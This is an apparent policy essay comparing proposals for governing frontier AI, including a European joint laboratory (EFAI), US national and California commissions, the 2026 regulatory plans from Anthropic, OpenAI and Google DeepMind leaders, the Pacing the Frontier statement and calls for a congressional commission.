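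The list is also long, with several priorities under each of cyberattacks, biological weapons, child safety, mental health, agents, open-weight models and loss of control. Researchers can easily agree to such a list because hardly any of them has to accept that their own subject matters less than someone else's. A fund or laboratory with a fixed budget would have to choose among these subjects, and the disagreements would probably return.

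The contributors considered the science of preventing AI-generated sexual abuse images fairly mature, and thought the main obstacles were standardisation and getting developers to adopt safeguards that are hard to remove. They also judged that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. A joint laboratory would do little in those cases, because the developers needed stronger reasons to use the methods they already had.

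### Laboratories that build models

People often use "CERN for AI" to mean a joint project to build powerful models rather than one to study their safety. In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, supported a €100 billion proposal of that name, according to a news report cited in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). That paper itself proposes a US-led partnership of companies and allied governments to develop frontier AI.

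Europe has since started a much smaller project. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), an announcement by the French president's office, describes a laboratory that combines public computing capacity with private investment. The private partners have committed €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion, which presumably includes some public support, and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

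EFAI appears to be the successor to the European Frontier AI Initiative, which France, Germany and the Commission had planned to launch in early 2026. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, supported the earlier plan in *Frontier AI initiative*. CFG argued that a non-profit would escape the commercial pressure to release models quickly and could try riskier ideas. It also wanted the laboratory to focus on models that people can understand and control, which would bring its work close to safety research.

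But EFAI's main purpose is to make Europe less dependent on American and Chinese providers. A laboratory that wants an advantage over foreign rivals has reasons to keep its best methods secret, and CFG expected EFAI to be a target for spies. A safety project has good reason to publish its methods, because it succeeds when other developers adopt them. If EFAI succeeds, it will also add another competitor to the race that worries many safety researchers.

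Building its own models would give EFAI one advantage for safety work. Its researchers could watch training from the start and inspect every parameter without negotiating with a company. How useful this access is depends on how close the models are to the frontier. CFG reports that the cost of developing a frontier model grows by a factor of 3.5 each year. At that rate, a model that cost €1 billion in 2027 would have a successor costing about €12 billion in 2029. EFAI has around €1 billion in all, so it would have to find much cheaper methods or fall behind.

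EFAI's initial funding is also more than thirty times the size of the Alignment Project's fund. The comparison is slightly unfair because EFAI's funding covers several years and the Alignment Project's covers a single round of grants, but it suggests that governments and investors pay for competitive models much more readily than for safety research.

### One laboratory or many groups

The best argument for a central laboratory is that some experiments have a minimum size. Sixty grants of £450,000 cannot together pay for training one frontier model. A central laboratory would also let researchers quickly share failed results, which they rarely publish. It might also be safer, because researchers could test a model with its safeguards removed at one well-guarded site, whereas sending the model to sixty universities would create sixty places from which someone could steal it.

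One argument against a central laboratory is that nobody knows which approach to alignment will work. Suppose that each of 60 small projects has an independent 5% chance of a breakthrough. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If a central laboratory spent the same money on 5 larger projects, each would need a 46% chance of success to do equally well. Each project would have twelve times as much money and would need to be about nine times as likely to succeed, but extra funding rarely improves a research project's chances that much.

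These numbers are invented, and the calculation overstates the small projects' chances, because approaches that share a mistaken assumption will fail together. It also assumes that a small project can succeed. Where an experiment needs a frontier model, a small grant may have almost no chance, and a central laboratory would then be the better choice. Mathematical theory and methods for studying open models therefore suit many groups, while experiments on how training shapes the largest models probably need a central laboratory.

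Funding many groups is also faster, at least at the start. The Alignment Project made its first awards less than a year after its launch, because the researchers already had offices and employers. The founders of a new laboratory have to agree on a site, a director and a way of making decisions before they hire anyone. CFG warned the European project against governing by consensus, citing earlier European ventures that had gone badly.

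CERN's experiments share an accelerator, but separate collaborations run them, and small groups within those collaborations usually begin the work that leads to a paper. Two collaborations, ATLAS and CMS, built different detectors and found the Higgs boson separately, which made the discovery much more convincing than one team's result would have been. An AI version could provide secure computing and supervised access to models at one site and let competing outside groups apply to use them. Casper and Mindermann list secure infrastructure for outside evaluators among their priorities, and it would cost much less than a laboratory that trained its own frontier models. Companies would still have to agree to put their models there.

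## National commissions and the 2026 proposals in the United States

Only a law could make unwilling companies open their models to outsiders. Most of the leading developers are American, so that law would have to come mainly from the federal government or the states. American politicians often appoint a commission before they legislate on a difficult subject, and two commissions on AI have already finished their work.

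### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence through a defence act in August 2018. Senior members of Congress from both parties chose 12 of its 15 members, and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the rest. Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, led it with Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence. Other members included Safra Catz, the head of Oracle; Andy Jassy, who then ran Amazon's cloud business; and senior AI staff from Microsoft and Google. The commission also had a university president, a NASA scientist and several former officials, but nobody from a civil liberties group.

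The final report, published in March 2021, was 756 pages long and warned that the United States was not ready to compete with China in AI. Most of it concerned money, talent, computer chips and military use. The commission finished before ChatGPT appeared and wrote little about losing control of AI, though it wanted only humans to authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

Its staff drafted legislation to go with the recommendations, so Congress could copy text straight into the annual defence acts. It did this several times while the commission was still at work. Any exact count of the recommendations that became law is debatable, because Congress adopted some only in part and had already been working on others. The fate of the main ones gives a better picture:

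| Recommendation | What happened |
|---|---|
| Subsidise chip factories in the United States | Congress authorised grants in 2021 and funded them in 2022 |
| Have the Pentagon's AI centre report to its top leaders | Congress required it in 2021 |
| Give academics shared computing power and data | Congress created a task force, and a pilot began in 2024 |
| Raise civilian AI research funding to $32 billion a year by 2026 | Funding stayed far below this |
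| Create a technology council under the vice-president | Not done |
| Found an academy to train digital staff for government | Not done |

The commission's advice was most successful where it matched what Congress already wanted, as with chips, and least successful where it required a lot of new funding or new institutions.

Members had a financial interest in much of this advice. When the commission started, Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft each had an executive on it, and all three were pursuing a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. The commission would go on to urge the Pentagon to use more AI. Schmidt sat on the board of Google's parent company until June 2019. CNBC reported in 2022 that he and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chair. It found no indication that he had broken any ethics rules, which suggests the rules were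 weak.

The commission also met in private at first. Some of its material was classified, so it could never have worked entirely in the open, but the law required more openness than its members had chosen. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued in 2019 to see the commission's records and attend its meetings. A federal judge ruled that December that the commission had to answer requests for documents, and in June 2020 that it had to open its meetings as well. The commission held a public meeting the following month, more than a year after it began work.

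### The California working group

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophe. He asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, to help find a better approach. They led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published a draft report in March 2025, took public comments and published the final version in June.

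The group had its own conflicts of interest, since Li had opposed SB 1047 and ran an AI start-up. But the group's report neither supported nor opposed any bill. It set out principles, summed up as "trust but verify", and drew on the history of tobacco, energy and internet security to show what happens when companies withhold evidence.

State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, already had a smaller bill, SB 53, before the legislature. Within weeks of the final report, he expanded it along the lines the group had recommended. Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

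| Working group's advice | SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Publish safety practices and test results | Yes: large developers must publish a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model |
| Report harmful incidents to the government | Yes, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Protect whistleblowers | Partly: the new protection is for employees who work on severe risks |
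| Have outsiders assess models, and protect them from lawsuits | No |
| Combine several measures when deciding whom the law covers, and update them | Partly: computing power and revenue, with a yearly review |

California therefore adopted most of the "trust" part but less of the "verify" part, leaving independent assessment out of SB 53. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, notes in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) that Illinois now requires independent verification of key disclosures. New York has a law similar to California's.

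The working group wrote a much shorter report than the national commission and had far less money, yet most of its main ideas became law within four months. But its job was much easier, because the governor wanted a bill he could sign, a senator was ready to write one, and disclosure rules cost the state very little.

### Three executives, three regulators

By 2026 the heads of the leading companies were asking for more than disclosure. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *Policy on the AI Exponential* on 10 June, Sam Altman of OpenAI published an article in the *Financial Times* on 1 July, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July. Altman's article dealt with international arrangements, but OpenAI had already published a blueprint for federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

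Each executive based his proposal on existing regulators. Amodei's model is the Federal Aviation Administration, the government agency that decides whether an aircraft may fly. Hassabis prefers the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body, funded by brokers, that polices them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Altman pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency and to global rules for aviation and finance, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

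| | Hassabis | Amodei | OpenAI and Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those that pass a set of capability benchmarks | Those above a threshold of computing power | The most capable |
| Who tests | A new standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | A government agency, or private testers it authorises | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American AI institute |
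| Is testing compulsory? | Voluntary at first | Yes | Yes, once CAISI has the capacity |
| Can a failed test stop a release? | Only after the rules become mandatory | Yes | No |
| Who pays | Mostly the industry | Not specified in the essay | Congress |
| Abroad | International standards that grow out of the American ones | A coalition of democracies | A US-led forum that gives members access to the technology |

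All three want someone other than the developer to test frontier models before release, and they want the United States to lead. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called this the first time the three had agreed in writing. All three also name cyberattacks and biological weapons as main dangers.

The plans from Amodei, OpenAI and Hassabis differ on what happens after a bad test result. Suppose testers find that a new model would help a novice make a dangerous virus, and the developer wants to release it anyway. Under Amodei's plan, the government could block the release. Under OpenAI's, CAISI could only recommend changes. The developer could go ahead but would have to publish the finding and explain its response. Under Hassabis's, the developer would decide during the voluntary phase, but later the model would have to pass the tests before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

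Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could release a model without penalty if CAISI missed its legal deadline for finishing an evaluation, for example because it lacked staff or equipment. That protects companies from a slow bureaucracy, but it also means that Congress would loosen the rules if it underfunded CAISI. The blueprint would also override state laws on the same risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that most of what OpenAI's scheme needs to work does not exist yet, and that policymakers, rather than OpenAI, would have to build much of it.

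A threshold based on benchmarks tracks danger more closely than one based on computing power, but a developer could avoid regulation by making its model score badly. Hassabis expects companies to want the "frontier" label for its prestige. That seems plausible while testing is voluntary, but less so once a failed test can keep a product off the market.

Amodei's plan gives the government the most power, and he asks for safeguards against political favouritism in its use. Events within days supported his concern. The June export-control order on Anthropic's two strongest models left the company negotiating for two and a half weeks with no established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). To avoid similar treatment, OpenAI agreed to release GPT-5.6 first to partners that the government had vetted. Hassabis told Axios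 that the episode was "a bit of a wake-up call". Washington was already deciding which models the public could use, so the practical question was whether it would follow known rules.

### Pacing the Frontier

Hassabis wrote that his standards body could, if necessary, coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which employees of those companies released that same month, is mainly about a slowdown. It now has 1,386 signatures, up from about 1,100 in early reports. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

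The statement's signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now. They argue that AI may soon do much of the work of AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control the results, and that society may then need to slow the research to gain time. They also argue that no company or country will slow down alone, because its rivals would overtake it, and that nobody yet has a way to make sure they all slow down together.

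The statement does not specify the tools, but they would probably include an agreed measure of how much AI is accelerating research, a way to check what a company is doing in its data centres, and a rule for when a slowdown starts and ends. OpenAI's blueprint covers part of the first tool, since it would make CAISI develop such measures urgently.

Quick detection would matter a great deal, because a company that feared cheating by a rival would have little reason to pause. Suppose all the companies agree to pause but one secretly carries on, and the length of task its models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, the fastest recent estimate. Its models will handle tasks about 1.5 times as long as its rivals' if inspectors take two months to notice, and about 3.2 times as long if they take six.

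More than a thousand people signed the statement, but the count does not show what most employees think, because those who disagreed had nothing to sign. The signatories also do not agree on everything. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wants companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved. Ilya Sutskever, head of Safe Superintelligence, warned that a bad implementation could make things worse. The statement is still unusual evidence because its signatories are asking for the means to impose a slowdown that would probably lose them money.

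On 12 September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind publicly agreed that the industry needed to pace development, according to Vinh Nguyen's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*. Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees and to let them publish without the companies' editorial control. Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, welcomed this but noted that AI companies often pay the evaluators and hire away their staff. He suggested that the companies fund a separate non-profit to pay the evaluators.

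### What the president and Congress have done

President Trump has acted several times, mostly without new legislation. In March 2026 he proposed a national legislative framework covering children, communities, creators, free speech, innovation and the workforce, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). An executive order in June put the NSA in charge of evaluating the risks of advanced models, while OpenAI wanted the civilian scientists at CAISI to do it, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). An intelligence agency knows a lot about cyberattacks but publishes very little. Nguyen complained in September that the White House had disclosed too little about its voluntary testing for Congress or the companies to judge how rigorous or fair it was.

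At the end of September the president hosted AI executives at the White House and announced that they had signed a voluntary accord. On 4 October he created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred term for AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report, lists Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as its leader. It lists the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office as members. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members too.

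The task force differs from a commission in its membership and authority. Its members are serving officials who report to the president and his chief of staff, and none is an AI researcher. They are supposed to consult consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups and companies, but those groups have no seats. Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force also has no statutory authority.

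The Super Intelligence Force started work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline and told AI companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). If the 120 days began then, they end in mid-February 2027. The task force cannot fine companies that fail to report, but the administration has other ways to pressure them, as the June export-control order showed.

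Clayton may also let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). This would be close to Hassabis's proposal. The details might also follow FINRA closely, since Fortune (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the SEC would oversee the new body. The SEC, which Clayton used to chair, has little expertise in AI, but it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and supervise them.

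Congress has done less. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have circulated a draft federal framework, and Lehane wrote in July that members of both parties in both chambers had made proposals. None of these seems to have become law by early December.

### Baird's commission

Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the commerce secretary in the Biden administration, thinks Congress is unprepared to write such a law. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (23 October 2026), she called for a bipartisan commission that would make its first report within six months. Its members would include the leaders of the relevant congressional committees, former officials, independent experts, and people from public interest groups and the private sector, including AI developers.

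Baird wants the commission to address what the federal government should do and what capabilities it lacks. It would also consider what developers and the businesses that deploy AI owe the public, and how the government should enforce those obligations. Finally, it would address how companies, agencies and allies should share information about risks, and which international agreements are most urgent, including with China.

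Having committee leaders as members is the most promising part of the design. The national security commission had no sitting legislators, while the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a cybersecurity commission created by the same 2018 act, had four. Congress put about 25 of the Solarium commission's proposals into the defence act that passed nine months after its report. Two commissions are too few to prove that including legislators helps, but legislators who helped write a recommendation have an obvious reason to promote it.

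Baird's precedents come from the history of US intelligence agencies. After the Cold War, when some in Congress wanted to abolish the CIA, a commission proposed redirecting the agencies towards new threats such as terrorism. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Markle Foundation, which Baird then led, convened a task force that took six months to work out how agencies should share information. The 9/11 Commission took up the task force's ideas, and Congress later made them law.

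The first precedent supports her less than she suggests. The commission foresaw the threat of terrorism, but the agencies changed too little. In a 2005 article, the political scientist Amy Zegart examined 12 studies of the intelligence agencies from the decade before the September 11 attacks. She found that 35 of their 340 recommendations had been carried out in full and 268 had led to no action. The second precedent led to a law, but only in December 2004, more than three years after the attacks killed nearly 3,000 people.

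### Would it delay action?

A commission gives politicians an excuse to wait, and waiting is harmful when AI advances this fast. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it would roughly triple during Baird's six months and grow by a factor of about 47 over the 20 months that the 9/11 Commission took.

Baird wants government safety reviews and independent reviewers inside the companies right away, while the commission works on the permanent law. This is possible, since Congress enacted some of the national security commission's proposals before its final report. In California, the working group's nine months of work delayed nothing, because the governor had already vetoed the alternative bill.

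A commission on frontier AI would also have less to find out than the 9/11 Commission did. The companies, the states and several think tanks have already written detailed plans, and the main disputes are over who should have the power to block a release and whether federal law should override state law. Six months of expert testimony would not settle these political choices, but a commission could help the parties bargain over them.

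### Would companies write their own rules?

Axios reports a fear of regulatory capture, in which rules meant to make AI safer end up protecting the biggest firms. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have the lawyers and security staff to get through a complicated certification process, but a start-up may not. The companies would also know more than their supervisors about what the tests can detect. Hassabis writes little about who would control the standards body, only that its board should include independent experts and open-source representatives, but he told Axios that independent members should be a majority.

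He would exempt all models below the frontier, which answers the complaint about start-ups except for those that build frontier models. The fear of soft standards is harder to answer. He concedes that companies would help to develop the first tests, but wants the body to write its own secret tests later so that nobody can train a model to pass them. Whether it wrote them would depend on its budget, most of which would come from the companies.

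Others accept the companies' involvement but would add outside control. Analysts at Brookings, a Washington think tank, want the G7 to accept the executives' offer on standards only if governments and civil society join the process and the results are enforceable. Nguyen wants Congress to authorise the self-regulatory organisation so that it could certify evaluators and enforce its rules. Either would improve on the Frontier Model Forum, which answers only to its members.

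Leaving companies out would not guarantee independence either. The government's tests are secret, and an administration could block a model because it disliked the company that made it. A body that could act only with both a public finding by independent testers and a government decision would be harder for either side to abuse. Amodei's plan comes closest to this, because it ties any blocking to an outside assessment and to four named risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

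### Can it bind anyone else?

American rules apply only within the United States, and Nguyen notes that businesses are already trying out open-weight models, mostly from China, for important decisions. Hassabis would apply his tests to every frontier model deployed in the United States, wherever it was developed. That would work for a foreign company that sells a service to Americans, but it would do much less about a model that anyone can download and run.

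Altman would attract other countries by offering them the technology if they follow the rules. Amodei would combine the offer with a threat, sharing chips within a coalition of democracies and denying them to adversaries. Both plans depend on a large American lead, because access to American models is worth less if free models are only a few months behind. Amodei's coalition might also make China less willing to cooperate, and any slowdown would need China's consent. Baird favours agreements with China because China also has reasons to fear losing control of AI.

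Checking compliance is also difficult. Inspectors can visit a uranium enrichment plant and measure what it produces, but outsiders see little of what happens inside a data centre, as SiliconANGLE points out. Governments would need the tools that *Pacing the Frontier* asks for even if they all wanted an agreement.

The United States may not want an international standards forum. The executives proposed one at the June G7 summit, but the summit produced no framework. The trade publication Capacity reported that the United States opposed multilateral agreements that could weaken its industrial advantage, and the country had voted against the UN panel four months before the summit. An American-led forum might suit the administration better, since it would not have to share control. But other governments would then have to trust a body that Washington ran, and the EU and Canada were already trying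 to depend less on American technology.

Domestic rules could still have effects abroad. A developer that has to pass an American test will probably sell the same tested model everywhere, and other countries could adopt the test without signing an agreement. The state laws spread this way from California to New York and Illinois. But all three legislatures were willing to act, and the states were not racing each other to build the most powerful AI.
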